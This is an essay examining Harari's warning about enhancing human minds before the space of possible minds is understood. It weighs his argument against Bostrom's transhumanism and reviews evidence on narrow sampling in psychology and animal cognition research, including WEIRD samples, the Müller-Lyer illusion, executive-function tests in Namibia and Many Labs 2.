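# The Limits of Our Knowledge of Possible Minds, and the Risk of Upgrading Human Ones

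## The argument that minds are being changed before they are understood

The space of possible minds, a term from the philosopher Aaron Sloman, is the set of all minds that could exist, including those that have never evolved or been built. Scientists have studied only a small part of it: humans (mostly from a few rich countries), some animal species and, more recently, artificial systems. People have nevertheless found ways to alter the human mind, including stimulant drugs, electrical brain stimulation, implants and the genetic selection of embryos. Some developers of these methods hope to use them on healthy people. Several writers warn that someone who changes a mind without knowing how it works, or what other minds are like, might destroy something valuable without noticing.

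Yuval Noah Harari, a historian at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, presents the best-known version of this worry in "The Ocean of Consciousness", a chapter of *Homo Deus* (2016), his book about what humanity may attempt once famine, plague and war have receded. Others agree that we know little about possible minds but reach a hopeful conclusion, and Harari's critics accuse him of presenting speculation as knowledge. Both disputes depend on a few words that people use loosely.

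### Mind, consciousness, intelligence, enhancement

A mind is whatever in a system perceives, learns, represents, chooses or feels. A honeybee has a mind in this sense because it learns where the flowers are, whether or not it feels anything. In *Homo Deus*, Harari defines the mind more narrowly, as a flow of subjective experiences such as pain, anger and love. The broader definition suits his argument better, because a careless alteration could damage someone's memory or judgement as easily as their feelings.

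Consciousness is subjective experience, such as the taste of coffee. A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. Intelligence is the capacity to solve problems and reach goals. A chess program has a narrow form of intelligence but, as far as anyone can tell, feels nothing. Harari stresses this difference, writing that intelligence is mandatory for armies and corporations but consciousness is optional.

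Enhancement, or upgrading, is a change meant to raise a healthy person's mental abilities or alter their states of mind. The same stimulant is a treatment when a patient takes it for narcolepsy and an enhancement when a rested student takes it to study longer. Harari sees the difference as political too, because healing the sick brings them up to a norm that everyone can share, whereas upgrading the healthy has no such stopping point.

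Chickens give some idea of how large the space of possible minds is. In *The Dangerous Populist Science of Yuval Noah Harari* (Current Affairs, 2022), the evolutionary biologist Darshana Narayanan points out that chickens have the three kinds of colour receptor that humans have, another for violet and some ultraviolet light, and specialised cells that help them track motion. A person with ordinary human language and reasoning but a chicken's colour vision would have a possible mind that, as far as anyone knows, has never existed.

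### Four premises and a conclusion

Harari writes for a general audience and does not lay his reasoning out in steps. Set out that way, it has four premises:

1. The minds that scientists have studied are few and unrepresentative.
2. Knowledge of those minds does not reliably predict minds unlike them.
3. The means to alter minds are arriving before that knowledge.
4. Those who choose the alterations have narrow aims.

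The conclusion is that people may lose capacities whose value nobody has recognised.

Harari grants that psychologists and biologists understand mental illness fairly well, after more than a century of research on patients. He says the same of the mental life of people whom researchers count as healthy, though most of these people come from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. We know the minds of Harvard psychology students in detail, he says, but know far less about those of Native American shamans or Buddhist monks. He thinks one cause is that modern Western culture has no respected class of people who seek out extraordinary states of mind, and regards anyone who tries as an addict, a patient or a charlatan. If he is right, recruiting more volunteers will not be enough to close the gap, because researchers would first have to regard such states as worth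 studying.

He supports the claim about prediction with a comparison to light. Human eyes respond to a tiny part of the electromagnetic spectrum, and the whole spectrum, according to the book, is about ten trillion times larger. The mental spectrum might be as vast, but the comparison is not evidence that it is. Physicists know how far the electromagnetic spectrum extends because they have a theory of it and instruments that detect the invisible parts. Nobody has either for states of mind. The comparison does illustrate that a creature's own faculties are a poor guide to how much lies beyond them.

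The book describes ways of altering minds that were available in 2016. Doctors at the Hadassah hospital in Jerusalem implanted electrodes in the brains of people with severe depression, and some of the patients reported that a lifelong feeling of dark emptiness had gone. The journalist Sally Adee tried a helmet that passes weak current through the scalp. In a shooting simulator without the current, she panicked and kept jamming her rifle. After the staff wired her up, she calmly shot all twenty of the attackers who ran at her, and the twenty minutes this took seemed to her like hardly any time. This is thin evidence that the helmet works, because it comes from one person, there was no fake helmet for comparison, and her second attempt would have benefited from the first. Harari is interested in what she wrote afterwards. The voices of self-doubt in her head had gone silent, for weeks she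 longed to put the electrodes back on, and she began to wonder who she was without those voices.

Harari (2020) put the premise about narrow aims most plainly some years later, in a speech at the World Economic Forum published as *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*. He said that governments, corporations and armies would probably use technology to enhance the skills they need, such as intelligence and discipline, and neglect compassion, artistic sensitivity and spirituality. The result might be people who are very clever and disciplined but shallow. In the book he goes further, suggesting that institutions might come to prefer downgraded humans, who cause less trouble.

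Harari's argument here needs a further premise, that mental capacities depend on one another. If an army raises its soldiers' discipline and ignores their compassion, the neglect alone does not make them less compassionate. They lose compassion only if raising discipline reduces it. Harari supplies the premise elsewhere, as an analogy.

### The inner ecosystem

The analogy appears in Harari and Myers (2017), *Homo Deus*, the transcript of Harari's talk at the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York. Over thousands of years, he said, humans gained control of animals, forests and rivers without understanding how complex the system was, and they unbalanced it "largely due to ignorance." People are also ignorant of the world inside them, especially of what keeps a mind in balance. If they start to manipulate that world, they may cause an internal ecological disaster like the external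 one.

To illustrate the difference between the two kinds of control, he points out that people learned long ago to kill a mosquito that keeps them awake, but have no such remedy for a thought that does the same. One can take the example further than he does, because the mosquito is also food for other animals, and the thought may be useful too. A worry that spoils a night's sleep sometimes concerns something the sleeper ought to deal with, so a person who could get rid of every such thought might sleep well but overlook problems that need attention.

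Harari's comparison makes the missing premise intelligible, and it shows that clever people can wreck an interdependent system while pursuing sensible goals. It cannot show that the mind is such a system, or that its present state is a balance worth preserving. Only experiments on actual enhancements could show that. Researchers can try a pill on fifty people before fifty million take it, and a volunteer can stop taking it, but nobody can do the same with a climate. An inherited genetic change would be harder to reverse. A loss in the mind would also be easier to overlook than the comparison suggests, because psychologists have no agreed inventory of what a mind contains, whereas ecologists can count the species in a forest before and after logging. Much of the damage to forests and rivers came from people who knew what they were doing and profited by it, so that part of the history supports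 Harari's premise about narrow aims more than his premises about ignorance.

### Ignorance of abilities, of experiences and of values

It helps to distinguish the kinds of "ignorance" that Harari treats as one, because a finding that reduces one kind may not reduce another.

People can be ignorant of which *abilities* a changed mind will gain or lose. Adee did not know beforehand whether the helmet would steady her aim. Ordinary testing can resolve this sort of ignorance, provided that someone thinks to test the right thing. Her simulator counted hits, but it could not measure whether she had also become worse at noticing a civilian or doubting an order.

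Ignorance of *experiences* means not knowing what it is like to have the changed mind. Counting Adee's hits would not have revealed the silence in her head; she had to report it. Listeners also need enough in common with the speaker to understand such a report. Most people know self-doubt and can imagine its absence, but a description of the colours that chickens see and humans do not would do little to help a human imagine them.

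Another kind of ignorance concerns *values*, meaning whether the change was for the better. Adee's longing for the electrodes might mean that the silence was good for her, or equally that it was only pleasant. Larger changes are harder to judge. Russell Blackford, a philosopher at the University of Newcastle in Australia, argues in *Destiny and Desire* that radical enhancement would alter the standards by which people later judge the decision to enhance. Their satisfaction would then be weak evidence that they had chosen well, since the procedure might have produced it. Harari had something similar in mind at Davos when he complained that technology gives politicians the means to create heaven or hell while philosophers have trouble conceiving what either would look like.

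His conclusion depends most on this last kind. Even if a laboratory measured every ability of an enhanced person, and the person described every feeling, we still wouldn't know whether what the person had lost mattered.

### The same ignorance as grounds for hope

The philosopher Nick Bostrom shares much of Harari's starting point, which he set out more than a decade earlier. He is one of the founders of modern transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to overcome human biological limits. In "Transhumanist Values" (2003), he argues that the thoughts, feelings and activities open to humans are probably a tiny part of what is possible. Just as chimpanzees lack the mental capacity to understand human philosophy or friendship, humans may be unable to imagine the life of a "posthuman", a being with capacities far beyond any that people now have. Bostrom reasons that it would be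 odd if such a small part of what is possible contained everything worth having. He concludes that some extremely valuable ways of living and feeling may lie outside it, and that people have reason to look for them.

Bostrom argues that such goods can be valuable to us, against the obvious objection that they would be valuable only to posthumans. He draws on the philosopher David Lewis's theory of value, which holds that something is a value for you if you would want to want it, were you perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. On that view, a thing can already be valuable to a person who has no conception of it, as music could be to somebody who has never heard any. So exploring beyond the human range need not mean giving up present values. In the later essay *Why I want to be a posthuman when I grow up*, Bostrom (2008) argues that some posthuman ways of being would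 be very worthwhile and that it could be very good for human beings to become posthuman.

Bostrom claims that some regions of the space of possible minds are good, and Harari that a careless step may lead somewhere bad. Both can be right. Suppose, to invent a figure, that one possible mind in a thousand is better than a typical human one. A vast space would still contain an enormous number of better minds, which is enough for Bostrom's claim. But a mind picked at random would be no better 999 times out of 1,000. Nobody proposes to pick at random, and a small change to a working mind is quite unlike a leap to an arbitrary one. How well we understand the space, and who has that understanding, therefore matters far more than its size, about which the two men hardly disagree.

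Bostrom's "Transhumanist Values" makes global security and wide access conditions of the transhumanist project. In "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity", he describes the transhumanist policy as embracing technological progress, defending human rights and individual choice, and acting against concrete threats such as the military abuse of bioweapons. That policy does not easily address Harari's worry, because nobody will act against a loss they don't recognise, and individual choice is a weak safeguard when the chooser cannot tell what is at stake.

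### Speculation presented as destiny

Harari's critics have ample grounds to object to how he presents the future. At the Carnegie Council he called it "very likely" that *Homo sapiens* as we have known it will disappear within a century or two, having upgraded itself into something more different from us than we are from Neanderthals. Half an hour later he told the same audience that nothing in the talk was a forecast. His book *Homo Deus* also reads like a forecast, but it ends with the statement that its scenarios are possibilities rather than prophecies. Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, accepts that statement in *More Than Human*, his friendly review in The American Scholar. In *Homo Deus as Utopian Myth*, the philosopher Jan Bentz (2025) instead reads the whole book as a transhumanist myth that presents one future as inevitable and then disowns the prediction on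 the last page.

Bentz is persuasive about the rhetoric, but less so when he presents Harari as an advocate of upgrading human minds, since Harari's chapter on consciousness describes the mixture of mind engineering, ignorance and narrow interests as "a recipe for trouble."

Narayanan argues in Current Affairs that Harari portrays speculation as certainty. She cites a damaging example, his claim in *Homo Deus* that the era in which humankind stood helpless before natural epidemics is probably over. Covid-19 arrived a few years later and, by official counts, had killed more than six million people by the time she wrote. A reviewer in Prospect (2016) made the milder criticism that Harari exaggerates the ideological and philosophical significance of recent discoveries.

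Harari's bad forecast about epidemics should lower trust in his other forecasts. But it does not weaken the premise that scientists have studied a narrow range of minds, because that premise describes existing research.

The premise about prediction holds only in a weaker form, that predictions become unreliable as minds become less familiar. Harari claims that once people can re-engineer minds, a process will begin that minds like ours cannot comprehend, so any attempt to describe the world of 2100 or 2200 is a waste of time. The economist Robin Hanson objects in *On Homo Deus*, a review published just before the book's American edition of February 2017, that Harari gives no argument for this. Hanson writes that we already understand many things about possible minds and how their features affect behaviour, and he sees no reason why we could not learn more. His favourite example is the brain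 emulation, a copy of a particular human brain that runs as software, which he thinks might be conscious and keep many human values. Such a mind would be very close to a human one, so the example tells us little about minds very unlike ours. Still, Hanson is right to reject the strong claim. Harari's argument needs only the weaker premise, and the strong one would undermine it, because nobody could warn that re-engineered minds will lack compassion if nobody can comprehend them.

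The premise about timing is the weakest, at least for genes. Harari asks why, if engineers can produce genius mice and monogamous voles, they should not produce genius or faithful humans. Narayanan answers with the gene for monoamine oxidase A. Researchers have linked low activity of this gene to aggression and violent crime, but many people with low activity are not violent, and children who have it very often thrive in loving homes. Editing the gene therefore would not reliably make a person gentler. This suggests that upgraded humans are further off than Harari implies, but it also supports his point about ignorance, since anyone who edited the gene anyway would not know what else they were changing. For drugs and brain stimulation, the premise does not depend on a prediction, because both are already in use.

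The remaining part of the argument is that those who choose have narrow aims. Harari says this is probably true of governments, companies and armies, and one can check it against what they pay for and measure. It is also hard to reconcile with any talk of destiny, because if the outcome were fixed, nobody's aims would affect it.

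## Which people and animals the study of minds has sampled

Harari's premise that scientists have studied few and unrepresentative minds is the easiest part of his argument to check, because researchers normally report which people or animals they tested. Several people have tallied these reports from the journals.

### Who takes part in psychology experiments

*The neglected 95%* (2008), by the psychologist Jeffrey Arnett, examined where the participants lived in studies published from 2003 to 2007 in six American Psychological Association journals, each the leading one in its branch of psychology. The United States, which has about 5% of the world's people, accounted for 68% of the samples. Together, the United States, the other rich English-speaking countries and Western Europe accounted for 96% of the samples but only 12% of the world's population.

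A decade later, *The Neglected 95% Revisited* (Thalmayer, Toscanelli and Arnett, 2020) applied the same method to 3,447 articles published in the same journals from 2014 to 2018.

| Where the participants lived | 2003–2007 | 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 68% | 62% |
| UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand | 14% | 14% |
| Rest of Europe | 13% | 17% |
| Asia | 3% | 4% |
| Africa, Latin America, Middle East, Israel | 1% or less each | 1% or less each |

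The American share fell slightly, and Europeans gained most of the difference. The American figure may be too low for one of the journals, because Arnett's method counts each country only once per article. An article with six American studies and one German study therefore counts as half American. When Thalmayer and colleagues counted every sample separately, the American share in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* rose from 60% to 74%, though the figures for the other five journals hardly changed.

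That journal became less dependent on students. By 2014–2018, undergraduates made up 39% of its American samples, down from 67%, and 54% of its foreign ones, down from 80%. Many researchers had switched to Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, which supplied 35% of the journal's samples. Its workers are a little more varied than students but still younger, better educated, less religious and more liberal than the general population.

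There is little sign that the people missing from American psychology journals appear in other journals instead. Thalmayer and colleagues tested this roughly by searching a large database of psychology publications for any mention of Africa, Asia, Latin America or the Middle East. In the earlier period, 5% of articles mentioned at least one of these regions, and in the later period 6% did. The true share is probably higher, because the search would miss, for example, a researcher in Lagos who never mentions Africa. When a journalist asked Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist now at Harvard, about progress, he said that the latest numbers showed no shift at all in the diversity of samples, according to InSight+'s *Representative research isn't really*.

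A narrow sample misleads only if people differ in the thing under study. Hearts from a single country would still show how hearts work in general, but Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) argued in *The weirdest people in the world?* that minds vary more than that. They introduced the acronym WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) and gathered published comparisons between Western participants and others. Among 23 groups who played economic games in which one player divides a sum of money with another, Americans were the most concerned with fairness. Americans were also at one end of the range in spatial reasoning, moral reasoning and ideas of the self. They differed even from other Westerners, and American undergraduates differed from other American adults. Psychologists had therefore based much of their account of human nature on people who were often outliers.

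One weakness of that review is that it draws on comparisons researchers had already chosen to make and publish, and a striking difference is easier to publish than a similarity. Participants may also understand the same experiment differently. Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, agree that the imbalance in recruitment is harmful, but suggest that results from the economic games may reflect different interpretations of the situation rather than deep psychological differences. If a visiting scientist hands a villager money to share, the villager might take it for a gift, a debt or a test of character, and behave accordingly. Researchers need to look closely at particular cases to tell whether participants' minds differ or only their interpretations of the experiment.

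### The line illusion and the carpentered world

The most famous case is a drawing that the German sociologist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer described in 1889. In it, two horizontal lines have the same length, but one ends in ordinary arrowheads and the other in fins that splay outwards. The second line looks longer, even to people who have just measured both.

In the 1960s Marshall Segall and his collaborators reported that this was not true of everyone. They showed twelve versions of the drawing to nearly 2,000 people in 16 societies. Students in Evanston, Illinois, experienced a strong illusion, while San hunter-gatherers in southern Africa seemed to experience almost none. Segall's team attributed the difference to carpentry, and the psychologist Richard Gregory proposed a mechanism. People who live among rectangular buildings see splayed fins where the walls of a room meet in a far corner,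 and arrowheads where the outside corner of a building points towards them. Their visual systems learn to treat the line with splayed fins as further away, and therefore as longer, since both lines cast equally long images on the eye. People who grow up among round huts would not learn this.

Henrich and his co-authors made the drawing their leading example. If they were right, psychologists had spent decades mistaking a by-product of Western architecture for a basic feature of human eyesight.

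The cultural explanation of this illusion is probably wrong. Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, bring together several kinds of evidence against it, much of it from minds that Segall's team had not considered. Researchers trained guppies to swim to the longer of two lines for food, then showed them two equal lines with arrow-like fins at the ends. The guppies swam to the one that looks longer to humans. They had grown up in a transparent tank with gravel and plants, and from inside a tank a fish sees only one of the two kinds of corner that Gregory's account requires. Other experimenters have found the illusion in pigeons, parakeets, horses, capuchin monkeys and bearded dragons. A parrot named Alex saw it too. According to The Brains Blog's *In Perception …*, his illusion disappeared under the conditions that weaken it in people, such as very thick lines or repeated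 viewing.

Evidence from blind people is even more telling. A medical project in northern India removed cataracts from nine children, aged 8 to 16, who had been blind since early infancy. Two days after the operation, as soon as their eye patches came off, every child judged the line with the splayed fins to be longer. When adults who have been blind all their lives trace a raised version with a finger, they also feel the illusion, as strongly as sighted people do. Gregory had once studied a man who recovered his sight after about fifty years and hardly saw such illusions, but that was only one patient.

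Amir and Firestone also went back to Segall's data. The three groups with the weakest illusion were the San, the Bété farmers of the Ivory Coast and a mixed group of labourers at a gold mine near Johannesburg. Of these, the carpentry theory predicted a weak illusion only for the San, as Segall's own team admitted. The team worked through interpreters and was not always sure what participants had been told, and one tester admitted wanting to correct people who gave the "wrong" answer. The team also discarded participants whose answers looked confused, in some groups more than half of them. If it had kept everyone, the Zulu sample would have been closer to the Western ones. Others had found the opposite pattern. In 1905 the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers reported that the forest-dwelling Uralis and Sholagas of India had a stronger illusion than any other group he tested, including the English.

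Together these findings make it very unlikely that Western surroundings create the illusion, but surroundings might still make it somewhat stronger or weaker. The newly sighted children, for example, said only which line looked longer, not how much longer. Schooling appears to matter little. PsyPost's *Carefully controlled study finds visual illusions are not affected by literacy* describes an experiment in which participants of similar social and economic status looked at 22 illusions, including Müller-Lyer's. The researchers found no sign that learning to read had changed what people saw.

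Culture may still affect other parts of vision. *Culture literally changes how we see the world* (Rogers, 2025) describes a study of the Coffer illusion, a drawing that contains both rectangles and circles. In the study, 96% of Himba participants in rural Namibia saw the circles first, while 97% of participants in the United States and Britain saw the rectangles first. The gap is large, but a difference in which pattern people notice first is more modest than immunity to an illusion.

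A narrow sample can hide real differences between minds, but widening it hastily can also create false ones. Segall's team travelled much further for participants than most psychologists do, and still went wrong. Fish and blind children settled the main question because they had not learned to see among Western buildings.

### Whether tests of self-control measure schooling

The second case, executive function, is closer to what people hope to enhance. Psychologists use the term for the top-down processes that control thought and action, such as holding information in mind, resisting an impulse or switching to a new rule. They usually treat it as a universal human capacity, and they measure it with a small set of standard tasks, some of which governments use to assess young children.

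In one task, an experimenter asks a child to sort cards by colour and then to sort the same cards by shape. In the industrial countries where psychologists usually work, most three-year-olds keep sorting by colour, while nearly all five-year-olds switch to shape. Researchers have linked this change to the maturing of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. But nobody had given the standard tasks to children with no exposure to schools or industrial life.

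Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *The cultural construction of "executive function"*, tested children in the Kunene region, on the border of Namibia and Angola. Some attended good schools, and others from the same closely related peoples attended none. The team also tested children in Britain, and Tsimane children in Bolivia, whose teachers often do not share a language with them. Before counting a child's result on the card-sorting task, the experimenters checked that the child could sort by the first rule, and at least 90% in every group could.

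| Children | Schooling | Number tested | Still using the old rule after age 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | good, in an industrial society | 76 | none |
| Kunene, schooled | good, in a rural society | 70 | 1 of 41 |
| Bolivia (Tsimane) | limited | 73 | 6 of 31 |
| Kunene, unschooled | none | 64 | 7 of 20 |

After the team allowed for age and sex, the odds that an unschooled Kunene child would switch were about 61 times lower than for a British child. For a schooled Kunene child they were about 8 times lower. (These are ratios of odds, which exaggerate the gap if one reads them as ratios of probabilities.)

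Memory tasks produced similar gaps. After hearing a list of words, 35% of the British children could repeat more than four of them, compared with 3% of all the others, although the British children were the youngest on average. People can hold roughly four items in mind without a trick such as silent rehearsal, so the British children may have learned one. All of the British children and 91% of the schooled Kunene children could repeat at least two words in reverse order, but half of the Bolivian children and most of the unschooled Kunene children could not, even after as many as four explanations with examples.

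A general delay in development, perhaps because of poor nutrition or stress, does not explain these results. Kroupin and colleagues argue that it would mean a third of unschooled Kunene children over ten had less mature brains than British five-year-olds. Yet Kunene ten-year-olds routinely look after livestock and younger siblings and collect food and firewood, jobs that no one would give to a five-year-old in Britain. Hardship could still have some effect on particular tasks.

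The comparison also doesn't prove that schools cause the difference. Nobody assigned the Kunene children to school at random, and families who send their children may differ from those who don't. The British children came from families who had volunteered for a university's science week. The researchers accept that schooling's causal role remains to be confirmed. Research on arithmetic gives their conclusion some support, however. O'Shaughnessy, Cruz Cordero and colleagues pooled data on more than 800 Tsimane children in *Diverse mathematical knowledge among indigenous Amazonians* and found full counters only among those who had attended school.

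The remaining dispute is over what "executive function" should mean and how to measure it. Kroupin and colleagues accept that people everywhere need some form of mental control, but think psychologists must choose whether the term means that universal capacity or the schooled skill that the standard tasks partly measure. In a letter to the same journal, *The case for contextually grounded executive function measurement* (2026), Mazzaferro, Obradović and colleagues call for measures that fit the setting in which people live. Kroupin's team answered in *Reply to Mazzaferro et al. and Niebaum* (2026) that fitting measures to settings has limits. Earlier experiments give some support to better-fitting tests, because adults with little or no schooling did better than schooled Westerners on less arbitrary tests of mental flexibility. But if each society needs its own test, psychologists lose a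 common scale for comparing them.

Researchers studying enhancement often use tasks of this kind to judge whether a drug has improved someone's thinking. A drug that raised scores might have improved a general capacity for control, or only the skill children learn in school of handling arbitrary lists and rules.

### The best evidence that the problem is exaggerated

The strongest reply to these worries comes from *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018), which retested 28 published psychology findings on 125 samples, with 15,305 participants in 36 countries and territories. Each sample completed about half of the experiments. These included the trolley problem, in which people judge whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one person to save several, and a test of the philosopher Joshua Knobe's finding that people are more likely to call a side effect intentional when it is harmful.

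Klein's team tried to replicate 28 findings and saw little sign of effects that appeared clearly in some places and vanished in others. That pattern would be expected if replications failed because the experimenters tested the wrong people, as critics often say. Fifteen of the findings replicated by the usual statistical standard, and those that failed tended to fail everywhere. The effects were also typically much smaller than the original ones, with a median of 0.15 standard deviations compared with 0.60 in the original studies.

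The team measured how much results differed between samples by estimating tau, the standard deviation of the true effect across samples. If tau is zero, the effect is equally strong everywhere, and its measured size varies only by chance. Only one of the 28 effects had a tau above 0.20, which the team regarded as moderate variation. Eight others had a tau near 0.10, and the rest had lower values. Results were similar on the whole in more and less WEIRD countries.

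Some well-known contrasts between cultures have also found little support in wider testing. Many psychologists hold that Westerners think analytically, focusing on separate objects, while East Asians think holistically, attending to the context. *Multi-site study finds no clear proof that "Western" respondents favor analytic thinking* (University of the Philippines, 2026) reports no clear evidence of this division across many sites.

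*Many Labs 2* suggests that human psychology varies less between countries than some people expect. But Klein's team could test only people whom the participating researchers could reach, mostly university students and online volunteers. A student in Turkey and one in Ohio differ in language, religion and income, but both have spent a dozen years or more in classrooms and are used to answering written questions from strangers. The team had also chosen findings that it could test quickly on a computer, which ruled out anyone who could not read.

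Klein's team would therefore have missed much of the variation that Kroupin's team found. In Kunene, the large gap on the card task was between schooled and unschooled children of the same peoples. A project that recruited students from every country would still have sampled only schooled people.

About half of the 28 findings failed to replicate. An effect that is close to zero everywhere cannot vary much from place to place, so its consistency is not evidence that minds are alike. Most of the effects that did vary detectably were among the largest. Klein's team established that educated people in many countries respond similarly to a range of short questionnaires. This is good evidence against the idea that nationality alone makes minds very different, but weak evidence about people without formal schooling.

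### Rats, mice and a few primates

Studying animals could greatly widen the range of minds sampled, but researchers have concentrated on a handful of the more than one million known species. The American psychologist Frank Beach complained of this in *The Snark Was a Boojum* (1950). The title refers to Lewis Carroll's poem about hunters who risk vanishing if their quarry turns out to be a boojum. Beach compared them to comparative psychologists, who had set out to study animal behaviour in general and whose science had vanished when they met the rat. He surveyed articles published from 1911 to 1948 in the main American journals of animal psychology. As the number of articles grew, the variety of species shrank, and about half of the experiments concerned the Norway rat.

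Neuroscientists later made a similar choice. Paul Manger and colleagues (2008), in *Is 21st century neuroscience too focussed on the rat/mouse model of brain function and dysfunction?*, estimated that about 75% of research effort went into the brains of rats, mice and humans. The main change since Beach's day has been a shift from rats to mice. Bart Ellenbroek and Jiun Youn (2016), in *Rodent models in neuroscience research*, describe how the use of mice grew relative to rats over two decades, largely because biologists had better tools for altering mouse genes.

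Rats and mice make good standard animals because they are cheap and breed quickly, and because a laboratory in Kyoto can repeat an experiment from Boston on nearly identical animals. For some questions, one species is enough. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out how nerves carry impulses by studying squid, which have a giant nerve fibre thick enough to hold an electrode. The same principles apply to human nerves because the mechanism is very old and widely shared. Researchers can't assume that a rat's fears, or its way of solving a maze, are shared as widely.

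The animals that scientists test may not be typical of their species. In *How STRANGE are your study animals?*, Michael Webster and Christian Rutz (2020) adapted the idea behind WEIRD to animals. They ask researchers to report an animal's social background, rearing, genetic make-up and experience of experiments, among other things, and whether it ended up in the study because it was easy to trap. A laboratory mouse that has spent its life in a small cage is unusual for its species, and a wild bird that walks into a trap may be bolder than those that stay away.

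Even primates are thinly sampled, though people care so much about the origins of human thought. *Collaborative open science as a way to reproducibility and new insights in primate cognition research* (2019), by the international collaboration ManyPrimates, reviewed several years of publications and found that the typical study tested one species, with a median sample of about seven animals. When chimpanzees at one zoo outperform capuchins at another, samples this small make it hard to tell whether the species differ or whether one zoo happens to have clever or well-practised individuals.

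To remedy this, the collaboration gave many species the same memory task at many sites. An experimenter hides food under one of several cups, waits for up to thirty seconds and lets the animal choose. The first round covered 176 animals of 12 species, and by 2022 the total was 421 animals of 41 species. That was the largest and most varied primate sample anyone had collected for such an experiment, but it left out most of the several hundred living primate species.

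### Large samples and related species

It is tempting to think that psychologists could make up for a narrow sample by testing more people, especially now that they can recruit thousands online. More participants reduce only one of the two errors in an estimate. If *b* is the bias, meaning the gap between the average of the group a researcher samples and the average of the group she wants to know about, *v* is the variance within the sampled group and *n* is the number of participants, then

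expected squared error = *b*² + *v*/*n*.

Raising *n* shrinks the second term towards zero and does nothing to the first.

Suppose 80% of people in rich Western countries would answer yes to some question, but only 30% of people elsewhere would. If Westerners are 11% of humanity, the worldwide figure is 0.11 × 80 + 0.89 × 30, or 35.5%. A researcher who asks 100 Westerners will get about 80%, with a margin of error of about 8 points. If she asks 10,000 Westerners, the margin will shrink to less than one point, but her estimate will still be about 44.5 points too high. She would do better to ask 100 people chosen at random from the whole world. Geneticists face the same difficulty, because most participants in their largest studies have European ancestry.

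Adding species helps only to the extent that the species are distinct. Chimpanzees and bonobos share many traits because they inherited them from a common ancestor that lived only one or two million years ago. If both pass some test, the ability may have evolved only once, so the two successes may not be independent evidence of how common it is among animals.

Joseph Felsenstein's *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (1985) explains how badly counting related species as independent cases can mislead biologists. Suppose 40 species belong to two families of 20, one with large brains and complex societies and the other with small brains and simple societies. A graph of the species would seem to show 40 separate cases of the two traits going together. But if the members of each family inherited both traits from its founder, there is only one comparison, between the two founders, and the traits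 may have coincided by accident.

A simple formula gives a sense of the scale. If every pair among *n* species is correlated to the same degree *r*, then their average is as informative as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

unrelated species. With *r* = 0.5, twelve species are worth about 1.8 independent ones and 41 species about 1.95, and no number of additional species would take the total above two. Real family trees are less regular, so biologists use methods that take account of each branch. The problem is more than theoretical, though. In the ManyPrimates data, closely related species had similar short-term memories, and relatedness explained more of the pattern than diet or social life did. Because relatives also tend to live in similar ways, the team could not fully separate the effects of ancestry from those of the animals' surroundings.

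Researchers therefore learn more from similar abilities that evolved separately in distant lineages than from testing another monkey species. For the same reason, guppies and parrots were especially useful in the dispute over the line illusion, though even they share a vertebrate ancestor with us and may have inherited the illusion from it. All animals ever tested descend from a common ancestor, so in that sense biologists have a single family of minds to study, however many species they add.

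### The claims that suffer most

A narrow sample barely weakens some claims. One parrot is enough to show that an animal with a brain far smaller than ours, and built differently, can be subject to the Müller-Lyer illusion. A narrow sample is more likely to lead to wrong claims about averages and normal ages of development, as the card-sorting task shows, but researchers can correct these by testing more kinds of people.

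Narrow sampling is a bigger problem for claims about limits. The British children could repeat more than four words from a list, but someone who had tested only children in Kunene and among the Tsimane might have concluded that no child could. The British scores don't establish a limit either, because they reflect only one kind of upbringing. Studies of ordinary volunteers also seldom include people with rare abilities or in unusual states of mind.

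Narrow sampling most weakens claims about which abilities depend on each other. If everyone in a sample has both of two abilities, or neither, measuring them cannot show whether a mind could have one without the other. In Kunene, some children who can be trusted with a herd of livestock still do not switch rules in a card game at ten or older. In Britain, children can switch by about the age of five, when they have also developed much else that adults expect of a child starting school. Researchers who had tested only British children would have had no reason to suspect that a child could mature in other ways without learning to switch.

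Harari fears that more discipline could mean less compassion. To judge this from existing minds, we would want to study people who were brought up in many different ways and whose discipline and compassion vary independently, but psychologists have mostly studied people who went to similar schools.

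## What exceptional abilities and unusual states of mind reveal

Ordinary studies seldom include the few people who already have what an enhancement would aim to provide, such as a far better memory or very high intelligence. Comparing them with everyone else is a kind of natural experiment, though an imperfect one, because they may also differ in many other ways.

A single person can show that a mind can have one ability without another. But to show that an ability has a drawback, researchers need to study many people, and whether someone has the drawback must not affect their chance of being included.

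### Luria's mnemonist

In the late 1920s a newspaper editor asked Solomon Shereshevsky why he never took notes in meetings. According to History Today's *The Death of a Mnemonist*, Shereshevsky replied that he remembered everything and repeated a passage of print word for word. The neuropsychologist Alexander Luria soon began testing him and studied him for about thirty years, calling him S. Luria once read S. the opening lines of Dante's *Inferno* in Italian, a language S. did not know. Some fifteen years later Luria asked for the lines without warning, and S. recited them perfectly.

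S. had synaesthesia, in which a stimulus to one sense also sets off sensations in another. A fence, for example, tasted salty to him. He memorized words mainly by turning each one into an image and placing the images along a street he knew well. A review of Luria's book in The New York Review of Books points out that this resembles classical and medieval memory systems, and memory athletes still use such techniques. So S.'s feats depended partly on a method that other people can learn.

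Shereshevsky also had difficulties. Art of Memory's *Solomon Shereshevsky*, a page on a website for memory enthusiasts, mentions distracting images and trouble with figurative language and recognising faces, which he found "very changeable". He also told Luria that he lived his personal life "as in a haze".

One case can't show whether S. struggled with abstract ideas because he remembered too much. His vivid imagery might have caused both the memory and the difficulties, or the two might have had nothing to do with each other. The public also knows S. mainly through one scientist. Mecacci (2013) explains in *Solomon V. Shereshevsky* that S. became famous only after Luria's book about him appeared in 1968. Luria had reasons for writing such a detailed portrait. In *The Making of Mind*, he contrasts "romantic" science with the classical kind, which breaks events into parts to find general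 laws and so loses much of the richness of life. A table of S.'s scores would have left out the salty fence, but his case alone can't establish a general law about memory.

### People who remember nearly every day of their lives

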